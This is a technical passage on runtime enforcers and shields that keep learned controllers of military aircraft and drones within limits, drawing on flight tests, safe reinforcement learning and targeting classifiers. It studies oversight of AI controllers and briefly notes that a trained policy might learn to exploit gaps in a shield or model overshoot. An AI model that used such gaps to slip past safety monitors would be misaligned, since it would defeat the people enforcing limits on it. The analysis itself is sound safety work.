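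For a small drone that can change its speed almost instantly, let h be its distance to a fence in metres and α(h) = 0.2h. At 100 metres, the drone may approach the fence at up to 20 metres per second. The filter reduces a policy command of 30 to 20 and leaves a command of 15 unchanged. At 50 metres the limit falls to 10, and it keeps falling as the drone gets closer, so the drone slows down and never crosses the fence.

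Distance alone doesn't work as h for a fixed-wing aircraft, because the aircraft can't slow to a stop. A usable h must account for heading, bank angle and everything else that affects how soon the aircraft can turn. Computing one becomes very hard as the number of these variables grows, especially since the controls have limited power.

### Simulating the way out

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid that calculation. Their enforcer, Guardrails, simulates an escape from the aircraft's current situation and measures how much room the escape would leave. Its designers have to supply a model of how the aircraft moves, a safety function h for the limits, and a backup manoeuvre k_b that returns the aircraft to a safe condition.

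The state x consists of eight quantities: roll, pitch and heading angles; north and east position; altitude; roll rate; and load factor, which is the g-force on the aircraft. For a boundary, h starts as the distance to the line, which the team converts into a time by accounting for speed. For an altitude floor, h is the height above it. To combine several limits into one, the team uses the smallest h.

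The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. A level turn at speed V and bank angle φ has the radius

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The load factor is 1/cos φ, so a 45-degree bank means 1.4 g and a 75-degree bank 3.9 g. A steeper bank turns the aircraft in less space but puts more strain on it and on anyone aboard.

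Guardrails then works out the margin h_I in three steps:

1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state x over the next T seconds. The predicted state after θ seconds is φ_b(θ, x).
2. It finds the smallest value of h along the simulated path, which is the closest the aircraft would come to breaking a limit.
3. It checks whether the aircraft would end up in the backup safe set, a smaller region where it can remain indefinitely by continuing the backup manoeuvre. A second function, h_b, is zero or more inside this region. For the turn, it shows whether the aircraft has come round far enough.

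The margin is the smaller of the two results:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

The implicit safe set consists of all states where h_I is zero or more. It is "implicit" because nobody writes down its shape, and the computer only checks whether the aircraft is currently in it. From any state in the set, the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within its limits for T seconds and brings it to the backup safe set, where it can stay.

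The patrol aircraft, flying at 100 metres per second, needed about a kilometre to turn parallel to a boundary straight ahead if it was already banked at 45 degrees. If it starts with its wings level and rolls at 10 degrees per second, it takes 4.5 seconds to reach that bank, and needs about 1,270 metres in total. If the boundary is 3,000 metres ahead, the simulated turn comes within 1,730 metres of it, or 17.3 seconds at the aircraft's speed. If T is 40 seconds, long enough to complete the turn, and the final state is comfortably safe, h_I is 17.3. At 1,270 metres from the boundary, h_I would be zero and the aircraft would have to start turning at once.

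### Blending the two commands

Guardrails sends the aircraft a mixture of the desired command k_d, from a pilot or a learned policy, and the backup command k_b:

k = (1 − λ) k_d + λ k_b, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The h in this formula is the margin h_I. At the edge of the implicit safe set, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control. Far inside the set, λ is close to zero and the desired command passes almost unchanged. Designers choose the constant β, which determines how suddenly control shifts. Singletary and colleagues prove that this blend keeps the modelled aircraft in the implicit safe set for any desired commands, subject to mild mathematical conditions on how the functions vary.

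To see how the blend enforces R1, suppose the patrol aircraft is approaching the boundary at a shallow angle, with the boundary on its right. The learned policy wants to roll right, towards the boundary, at 20 degrees per second. The backup turn would roll left at 10 degrees per second. With β = 0.5 and h in seconds, the aircraft receives these commands:

| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Roll rate sent to the aircraft |
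|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | +19.8° per second |
| 4 | 0.14 | +15.9° per second |
| 2 | 0.37 | +9.0° per second |
| 1 | 0.61 | +1.8° per second |
| 0 | 1 | −10° per second |

At h = 2, for example, λ is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the command is 0.63 × 20 + 0.37 × (−10), which is about +9. The roll changes direction at a margin of about 0.8 seconds. Doubling β to 1 would delay the intervention, so the command at h = 2 would still be about +16.

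The blend is simpler to compute than the filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe. It does not need to search for the closest safe command or calculate how the margin responds to each small change in the state, and that calculation becomes computationally demanding for a model as large as an aircraft's. But the blend also changes commands that are already safe. If the policy commanded a left roll at 20 degrees per second with one second of margin, the formula would reduce the rate to about 14, because λ depends only on the margin and not on whether the command is safe. The aircraft would still be safe but would turn away from the boundary more slowly than the policy commanded.

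### Fourteen attacks on the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16, between 9 and 20 September 2024. Over five flights, they completed all 14 planned test points. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. To the team's knowledge, no one had previously used a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

In the altitude test, Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within the band. The blending value λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. λ dropped quickly to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling.

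The boundary test resembled R1. The pilot flew straight at an invisible line on the map, and Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to it. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot repeatedly commanded a hard roll towards the forbidden side, but Guardrails had almost complete control by then and the aircraft held its course along the line.

Later tests combined a boundary, an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g. In one, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it inside the boundary, then returned control when the pilot flew away from it. The pilot then rolled the other way and flew at the boundary again while descending to the floor. When the pilot pulled up hard, Guardrails allowed the climb but held the commanded load factor at 4 g. Another test lasted ten minutes and included several such maneuvers.

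The aircraft exceeded some g-limits by fractions of a g, even on some completed test points. Guardrails enforces these limits by capping the load factor it commands. In its model, the real load factor approaches the command smoothly and never goes past it. The real control system is more complicated, so the measured load factor sometimes overshot. The team could prevent this with a lower cap or a better model.

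The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor. As the margin shrank, the backup took more control and pushed the aircraft back. As the margin grew, the pilot regained control and the cycle repeated. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control, and Guardrails already intervened rather far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues cite *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) as an early step towards reducing the bouncing while keeping some control for the pilot.

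### What the guarantee covers

No learned policy flew the aircraft in these tests. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for AI controllers as well as pilots, and the proof doesn't depend on where the desired commands come from. A determined test pilot also tests the system hard. But the proof applies to a model of the aircraft, and a learned policy may expose differences between the model and the aircraft that a pilot would not. For example, a policy can reverse its commands many times a second, and if developers trained it with the enforcer running, it might learn to use the overshoot. Fourteen test points provide little evidence of how often this would happen, since even 14 flawless, independent trials would only rule out failure rates above 19%.

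The model treats the aircraft as a point that always flies exactly where its nose is pointing, and it leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. The patrol aircraft takes about 18 seconds to turn from level flight to a course parallel with the boundary. A 20-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the boundary would carry it roughly 370 metres further than the model predicts, so an aircraft that began its turn at the last moment that is safe under the model would cross the boundary.

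The X-62A also lost speed rapidly in some flight tests, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the airflow. Without such limits, an enforcer could keep an aircraft inside its boundary by flying it in a way that leaves it unable to turn properly.

Singletary and colleagues defend simplified models by pointing to drones and walking robots that have stayed safe with much cruder models, and to theory that extends guarantees from a simple model to the full system. This defence is reasonable if engineers allow for the difference between the two. For example, they could draw the patrol aircraft's working boundary 500 metres inside the real one. They have to base that margin on measurements of the particular aircraft in the worst wind in which it will fly, because the proof doesn't establish how large it should be.

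### Learned pilots on the same aircraft

Learned policies had by then flown the X-62A in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Four teams uploaded their AI agents in December 2022 and flew them against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results. In September 2023, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

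*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme's engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The software on the last flight therefore differed greatly from the software on the first. An enforcer that stays the same while the agent changes would be especially useful in such a programme.

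The teams mainly trained and tested the agents to follow the rules. The defence department said this came "in advance of formal verification methods" for AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The requirements included staying within the aircraft's performance limits, avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and obeying combat training rules.

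Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, and none had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the pilots could have prevented a collision. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

The aircraft also has an automatic safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that tracks quantities such as airspeed, roll rate and g-force, and switches off the experimental controller when any of them leaves its permitted range. This is a switching design like Simplex, but the fallback is a person.

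A later project, Have Remy, used a similar arrangement in autumn 2025. Aerospace America reported that AI agents tried to evade simulated missiles, and that the crew took the controls once an agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded its safety parameters. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and says the company's engineers developed and tested updates to the agents within hours.

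One agent surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose down to turn left, which lifted them out of their seats under negative g. In its g-limit test, Guardrails allowed nothing below 0.2 g, so the same limit would have prevented this manoeuvre. That limit protects people, and an uncrewed aircraft could use a wider range, depending on what its structure can withstand. Keeping the pilot's limit would rule out manoeuvres that might save the aircraft from a missile.

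In April 2026, the Test Pilot School combined an outside company's autonomous agent with safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes both as parts of a test campaign called HAVE HOLIDAYS. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) adds that the school used the agent to evaluate the updated rules. This is the closest public counterpart to a Guardrails test with an AI pilot, but neither account gives results or explains how the rules work.

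### If the enforcer itself fails

Hobbs and colleagues planned and examined a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a boundary. The aircraft's own monitor would back up the filter, and a safety pilot would back up the monitor.

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis starts from unacceptable losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and works back to the signals that could cause them. For each signal between components, analysts consider what would happen if it never came, came at the wrong time, lasted too long or too briefly, or came when it was dangerous. They then write requirements to prevent these cases. Analysts can therefore find accidents in which every component works as designed.

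The proof behind a filter assumes that the aircraft starts in the safe set, and changing the boundary in flight can violate that assumption. If a commander moved the boundary to a line 500 metres ahead of the patrol aircraft, which would need 1,270 metres to turn, no command could keep it inside. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require each new boundary to be checked before it reaches the filter. They also assume that the safety pilot is flying whenever the boundary changes.

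One protective layer can also disable another. If the filter made a turn steeper than the aircraft's own monitor allows, the monitor would switch off both the neural network and the filter, and the safety pilot would have to finish the turn. The filter must therefore stay within the monitor's limits, but the team did not settle how much margin this requires.

Some conditions are desirable but not required. For example, a wingman may pass briefly through the leader's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, but shouldn't stay there. Hobbs and colleagues leave such conditions to the network's training and require that the safety pilot know the filter doesn't enforce them. They also propose testing networks trained with and without the filter, which could help show whether a network comes to depend on it.

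If the filter fails or can't find a safe command, it must send an error signal that automatically hands control to the safety pilot. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot aboard, and although an operator on the ground might take over, a jammed radio link would prevent that. The patrol aircraft would need another automatic fallback, such as a simple controller that circles at a safe altitude well inside the boundary. This controller should have its own position sensor, because a satellite-navigation failure could otherwise disable both it and the filter. Have Leash also assumed daylight, good weather and no opponent, and a combat aircraft can't count on any of these.

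### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is now testing uncrewed fighters that will have no safety pilot. In February 2026, General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A with mission software from Collins Aerospace. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes how engineers connected this software to the aircraft's flight control system. For more than four hours, the software directed the aircraft to carry out commands from an operator on the ground. Separate flight software handles the aircraft's automatic take-offs and landings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

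This division is convenient for runtime assurance because an enforcer between the mission software and the flight controls could stay in place when the Air Force changes supplier or retrains a policy. But the division alone doesn't enforce rules, since the flight software may carry out a command perfectly and still take the aircraft across a border.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested an enforcer that covered only the vehicle's physical safety. They simulated cars with a faulty route planner that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted the fuel needed to finish. A Simplex enforcer watched for collisions and for cars leaving the road. In 108 runs, it detected none of the planner's faults. The cars completed 44% of their missions and entered restricted zones in 31% of runs, the same rates as with no enforcer.

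The result follows from what the enforcer checked, since a car can enter a restricted zone without hitting anything. Tsai and Hariri then tried a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would lead to unsafe driving or make the mission impossible to complete. Success rose to 73%, and restricted-zone violations fell to 15%. Each check took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so computing time was not the obstacle. The remaining violations show that adding a rule to a monitor doesn't guarantee that it will catch every breach or that its fallback will work.

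The patrol aircraft's enforcer can therefore uphold a limit only if the limit appears in h or in some other check. R1 fits into h because it concerns position and movement, but R3 doesn't, because an authorisation is either valid or not and no blend of "release" and "hold fire" makes sense. Rules of that kind need enforcers that permit or forbid whole actions, such as the automaton for R3 or a shield.

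## Shields that restrict what the machine may choose

A shield is an enforcer that designers compute in advance from a model of the machine and its surroundings. It allows an action only if the machine could still avoid every violation afterwards. A shield allows or forbids whole actions instead of blending two steering commands as Guardrails does, so it can also handle choices such as "release" and "hold fire".

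### Working backwards from the boundary

Consider a drone on a row of cells numbered 0 to 10. In each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, then moves forward by its new speed. The speed can't fall below zero, and the only rule is that the drone must not go past cell 10. Designers would compute a shield for it as follows:

1. List every state, meaning every combination of cell and speed, and work out where each action leads.
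2. Mark the forbidden states, which are all those beyond cell 10.
3. Mark a state as lost if every action in it leads to a forbidden or lost state. Repeat this until a round finds no new lost states.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to another remaining state.

Every state with a speed of 6 or more is lost, which leaves 66 states with speeds from 0 to 5. The first round marks ten of these as lost, including cell 9 at speed 3, where even braking takes the drone to cell 11. The second round marks six more, including cell 8 at speed 3, where braking leads to cell 10 at speed 2, which is already lost. The third round marks three states, the fourth marks one, and the fifth marks none, so 46 safe states remain.

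A formula gives the same result. A drone that brakes in every step from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops. Speed v at cell x is therefore safe if

x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 10

At cell 6 and speed 3, the left side is 6 + 3 = 9, so the state is safe. The drone has three actions:

| Action | New speed | Next cell | Earliest cell where it could stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
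| Brake | 2 | 8 | 9 | Allows |
| Keep speed | 3 | 9 | 12 | Forbids |
| Accelerate | 4 | 10 | 16 | Forbids |

All three actions would keep the drone inside the boundary on the next step, so an enforcer that checked only the next position would allow them all. But two of them would leave the drone unable to stop in time, and the shield allows only braking. Every safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state, so a drone that starts in a safe state can always stay in one. The shield forbids no more than it has to, because every action it blocks would lead to a lost state.

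The environment can also affect the machine, so designers treat the calculation as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. Suppose a gust may push a moving drone one extra cell in any step. From cell 6 at speed 3, braking could now take the drone to cell 9 and then to cell 11, so this state is unsafe. The possibility of gusts shifts the last safe cell at speed 3 from cell 7 to cell 5.

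In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) extended shields from conventional control systems to machines that learn by trial and error. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds, letting in up to two litres per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

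### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues described two places for a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the policy chooses and gives it a list of the allowed actions. A post-posed shield acts after the choice, passing on an allowed action and replacing a forbidden one. At cell 6 and speed 3, the preemptive shield would list only "brake". If the policy chose "accelerate" there, the post-posed shield would replace it with "brake".

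Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same table of safe states (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*). In practice, the policy under a preemptive shield must be able to handle a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step, whereas a post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield.

A post-posed shield has to pick a replacement for an unsafe action, and several actions may be safe. At cell 6 and speed 2, for example, the drone may brake or keep its speed, but not accelerate. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank several actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. The shield picks an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

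*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared both types on control problems such as a car's cruise control and an oil pump, and found that agents with a preemptive shield outperformed those with a post-posed one. The patrol aircraft could give its policy a list of permitted actions to help it plan, but the aircraft would still need a check between the policy and the weapon, in case a software fault made the policy choose an action not on the list.

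### What a shield does to learning

A policy that learns by trial and error normally discovers that an action is dangerous by taking it, and a shield prevents most of these attempts. Alshiekh and colleagues found that in a simulated driving task, an unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while a shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, shielding prevented violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing how well the agent played.

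More recent results are similar. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery floor beside lava. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, which shows that a good score on the task is weak evidence of safety. Agents with shields that tolerated a small risk earned high rewards early and had few accidents.

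Designers of a post-posed shield must decide what the policy learns from a correction. Suppose the drone's policy proposes to accelerate at cell 6 and speed 3, and the shield brakes instead. If training credits the resulting reward to "accelerate", the policy learns that accelerating there works well, which is true only while the shield is on. Without the shield, the drone would reach cell 10 at speed 4 and leave the boundary in the next step.

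The alternative is to penalise every proposal the shield corrects. The policy then learns to avoid forbidden actions without carrying one out, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still propose some. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in either case.

A penalty for corrections can also make the policy perform worse. In one experiment, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions while avoiding walls and another moving robot. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route; the others settled on worse ones. Penalties for violations cannot replace a shield either. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* tested penalties of up to 1,000 points and found that higher ones improved safety but did not guarantee it.

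For a military machine, the better route may not be worth the extra forbidden proposals. If training without penalties made the patrol aircraft's policy propose forbidden releases ten times as often, the shield would have to be ten times as reliable to meet the same target. Penalties reduce the number of forbidden proposals, but the policy may still learn to use gaps in the shield, because it loses no points for a forbidden release that the shield misses. Running the trained policy in a simulator with the shield switched off would show how much the policy depends on it.

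### Speed, acceleration and the cost of large models

The drone's shield is a table with 66 entries, but real aircraft need far larger models. Guardrails described the X-62A with eight quantities. Dividing each into only 20 steps would give 20⁸, or about 26 billion, states. Guardrails avoids enumerating these states by simulating an escape only from the aircraft's current state, but a shield must cover every state that might arise.

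Designers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the rule. In the driving task, the shield needed information only about which sides of the car were close to a wall, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in two seconds. A simplified model must still include everything the real system could do. It will usually also include some things the system couldn't do, so the shield blocks some harmless actions.

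Rules about smooth movement make the model larger again, because they depend on more than one position. Two consecutive positions give a speed, three an acceleration, and four the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. An aircraft may have to limit all of these to protect its structure or cargo. Cano and colleagues call such rules differential safety properties. A rule about the k-th rate of change depends on k + 1 consecutive positions, but they prove that the shield has to store only k of them, because the action being considered determines the last one. They also prove that some rules require storing all k.

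Even so, the number of possible histories grows quickly. A grid of 65,000 cells has more than four billion ordered pairs of positions. Cano and colleagues therefore solve the rules one at a time, starting with the simplest. If a sequence of positions breaks the speed limit or makes a collision unavoidable, the computer drops it before considering acceleration. This produces the same shield as solving all the rules together.

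One test compared three methods on a simulated car that drives towards a wall while disturbances shift it by up to one cell per step. On a grid of 441 cells with five limits, the standard method took 53 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes of memory. Storing one fewer position reduced this to 8 seconds and 0.8 gigabytes, and solving the rules in order reduced it to 2.5 seconds and 0.13 gigabytes. On a grid of about 65,000 cells with four limits, only the last method finished within the 60-second limit, taking 24 seconds.

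The saving depends on how many sequences the early rules eliminate. When the researchers loosened the limits and gave the car a higher top speed on the same large grid, the early rules eliminated nothing and all three methods timed out. In simulated drives, shields with more limits kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns but made it take longer to finish.

### When some risk is unavoidable

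The shields so far assume that the machine can always avoid a violation. If every action carries some risk, no state is safe in this strict sense, and even where a riskless option exists, the shield may block nearly everything else. Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of a violation over the whole mission. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this makes shielding much harder. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to several possible states with known probabilities.)

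The risk of an action can depend on what the machine has already done. Suppose a drone flies a route in three stages, with a 20% limit on the total probability of a crash. The last stage has an unavoidable crash risk of 10%. In each of the first two, the drone can choose between a riskless path and a shortcut with a 10% risk. Taking one shortcut brings the total risk to 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both brings it to 27.1%. At the second stage, the shield therefore needs a record of whether the drone took the first shortcut.

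A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it is too much riskier than the safest one available at that moment. It doesn't track the risk from earlier actions, and Heck and colleagues show that many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total.

They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit and still allow every policy that meets it. Suppose the crash probability must not exceed 50%, and the wind blows a drone into valley A or valley B with equal probability. Each valley has a safe path and a shortcut on which the drone always crashes. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one valley meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes. When the drone proposes the shortcut in A, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in B. A shield that allows both shortcuts therefore allows the policy that always crashes, and one that forbids either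 shortcut blocks a policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that guarantee the limit and allow as much as possible without breaking it. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add choices that the agent has proposed, checking each time that the worst allowed policy still meets the limit. They can take these proposals from a log or collect them as the agent operates. In one test, an agent that ignored safety delivered goods by drone in a simulation, with a 20% limit on crashes:

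| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Shield that allows only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Shield built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Shield built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The δ-shield had no effect here. The shield built during operation could answer about 700 queries a second, far more than an enforcer that checks ten times a second would need. However, it may add new choices only between missions. If it added them during a flight, it could allow the shortcut whether the drone was in valley A or valley B, and the guarantee would fail.

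A limit for the whole mission suits physical risks such as gusts near the boundary in R1, but it suits R2 less well. No bomb is perfectly accurate, so every release near a hospital carries some risk that the bomb will land too close. Some of these shields permit riskier actions once the machine has acted safely for long enough. Such a shield could allow the patrol aircraft a dangerous strike near a hospital because it had acted safely elsewhere. To rule this out, a commander would have to set a limit for each release.

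### Errors in the model

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model covers what happens. If designers left out gusts, the shield would allow the drone to be at cell 6 with speed 3, and a gust could then push it over the boundary. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into their method, whose guarantee no longer holds once the environment does something the model excludes. A shield could at least detect such an event and raise an alarm, because it can compare each new state with those the model allows.

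Probabilistic shields also need the probabilities of events, which designers often have to estimate from data. If no gust occurs in 100 trials, the true probability of a gust could still be 3% by the rule of three, but a shield that used the observed rate of zero would ignore gusts.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with a range and compute the shield for the worst values within the ranges. They set the ranges wide enough to be 95% confident that all of them contain the true values. If all the ranges do, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit.

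In three simulated environments, they compared this method with shields based on single estimates, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the single-estimate shields often missed the required safety level, even though their agents earned high rewards. The shields based on ranges met it but were overcautious when data were scarce, and in one environment the smallest samples left the ranges too wide to build a shield. With more data, their agents' rewards approached those of agents shielded with a perfect model. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

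The ranges cover only the error from a limited sample. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of trials can prove an event impossible, so designers must either know which events can occur or assume a minimum probability for each. An opponent can break both assumptions by doing something that never appeared in the data. The samples in these experiments also came from a simulator, so any differences between it and the real world would carry over into the shield.

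### A fixed shield for a learned drone pilot

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a small camera drone that originally used a partly learned safety layer. Five neural networks predicted what the drone's image encoder would produce next, and the drone slowed or stopped if their predictions disagreed too much. A separate rule limited the drone's speed according to the free distance visible in the current image.

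In simulated forests, a policy trained to imitate an expert failed all 60 of its missions. It had learned to repeat its last command almost regardless of what the camera recorded. After further training on situations the policy itself had got into, a new version completed 21% of 180 missions. Lee recorded 27 of its crashes in detail, and the learned fallback was not active in the last second before any of them. One weakness of such a layer is that all five networks depend on the same image encoder. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar scene as if it were familiar, the networks can agree and still be wrong.

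Lee then added a shield with fixed rules and no learned parts. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds after the camera records them, limits how fast the drone may approach them, and slows sideways or backward flight into areas outside the camera's view. If the drone gets too close to an obstacle, the shield makes it retrace its path. Unlike the shields above, this one was not calculated backward over all states, and Lee states that it carries no safety guarantee.

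| Outcome of 180 missions | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

Five other versions of the policy improved by similar amounts, 30 to 34 percentage points. Lee had revised the shield after a trial on 36 of these missions, but the completion rate on the other 144 was almost the same, at 52.1%. All the obstacles stood still, and the drone averaged little more than one metre per second, so the results provide little evidence about fast flight or combat.

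The shield also passes its corrected command back to the policy as the "last command". Lee suspected that this explained part of the improvement, because a policy that copies its last command would continue in the direction the shield had chosen. But two versions that did not use the last command to choose their actions improved just as much, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on copying.

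Many of the remaining crashes happened while the shield was steering. With the shield's first version, the drone crashed 11 times in 36 missions. The shield was steering in 10 of those crashes, mostly moving the drone towards obstacles beside or behind the camera. With the revised version, the drone crashed nine times on the same missions, seven of them while the shield was steering.

In two of those nine crashes, the drone hit the ground while descending at about 3 metres per second. The shield orders a climb when the drone is less than 0.8 metres above the ground, whatever its speed. Reaching 0.3 metres counts as a crash. At 3 metres per second, the drone falls from 0.8 to 0.3 metres in 0.17 seconds, but it needs 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command. This is the same mistake as checking only the drone's next cell, because the drone was still at a permitted height when it became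 too late to prevent the crash. Lee plans to make the shield check the predicted height and limit the speed of descent near the ground.

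## When the enforcer misjudges the situation

Lee's drone hit the ground because its shield checked the wrong quantity. Even a shield that checks the right quantity can fail if its data are wrong. In the expression E(a, s), s is the enforcer's estimate of the situation, but the law applies to the actual situation. When the two differ, the enforcer can allow an action that breaks its rule while its records show compliance.

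Under R2, for example, the enforcer protects only the sites on its list. On 28 February 2026, a US air strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. US intelligence databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

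The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October 2026, so these accounts rely on officials who spoke to reporters. The accounts don't show that an AI system chose the target. But an enforcer that took its list of protected sites from the same database would have found no school there and allowed the weapon's release.

### When lawful targets are rare

Some rules depend on a classifier, a trained function that sorts what a sensor records into categories. Suppose the patrol aircraft's commander adds a rule that it may strike only military vehicles. During a mission, the aircraft observes 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. The classifier recognises 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly accepts 2% of everything else:

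- Correctly accepted: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Wrongly accepted: 0.02 × 980 = 19.6, or about 20

The check passes nearly all lawful targets and only 2% of other objects, but the other objects outnumber lawful targets by 49 to one. It therefore passes about as many other objects as lawful targets, so roughly half of the objects that pass are unlawful to attack.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measures these two problems separately. The false negative rate is the share of real targets that a detector misses, here 5%. The false discovery rate is the share of its detections that are wrong, here 51%. Only the false discovery rate depends on where the machine operates. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, as might happen in a tank battle, the same classifier would accept 475 correctly and 10 wrongly, a false discovery rate of 2%. In a town with only two lawful targets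 among 1,000 objects, the rate would be 91%. This supports Arkin's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to high-intensity wars between states.

The commander can also demand a stricter threshold, so that the classifier accepts an object only on stronger evidence. The last two rows of this table use invented rates to show the trade:

| Lawful targets recognised | Other objects wrongly accepted | Correct acceptances | Wrong acceptances | False discovery rate |
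|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 19 | 19.6 | 51% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 16 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |

At the strictest setting, the aircraft wrongly accepts about one in every 5,000 objects it observes, but it rejects half of the lawful targets. That may be a good trade-off over a quiet coast, but such a low error rate is also harder to verify. By the rule of three, testers would have to show the aircraft 15,000 objects that are not lawful targets, without one wrong acceptance, to support a rate of 0.02%, and those objects would have to resemble the ones the aircraft will meet.

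### Confidence in new conditions

A threshold applies to the classifier's confidence, a score between 0 and 1. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. For instance, about 60% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct, as *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) explains. The certainty threshold in Arkin's governor works as its users intend only if the scores are calibrated.

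Engineers often calibrate a classifier after training by comparing its confidence with its actual accuracy on labelled examples and computing a correction. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) points out that such methods assume the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Ovadia and colleagues found calibration gets worse in changed conditions even where accuracy partly holds up. It adds that larger models and more training data tend to help.

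Suppose a commander sets a threshold of 0.95, accepting that one in 20 objects with that score will be misidentified. If only 70% of those identifications are correct in fog, errors are six times as frequent as the commander accepted, but the scores look the same as before.

Confidence can also mislead when only the mix of objects changes. Suppose developers trained and calibrated the classifier on images in which half the objects were lawful targets, and it gives a confidence of 0.9 that an object is a lawful target, or odds of 9 to 1. If the field contains 20 targets for every 980 other objects, the corrected odds are 9 × 20/980, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies such corrections. They require an estimate of the new proportions and assume that each type of object still looks as it did in training.

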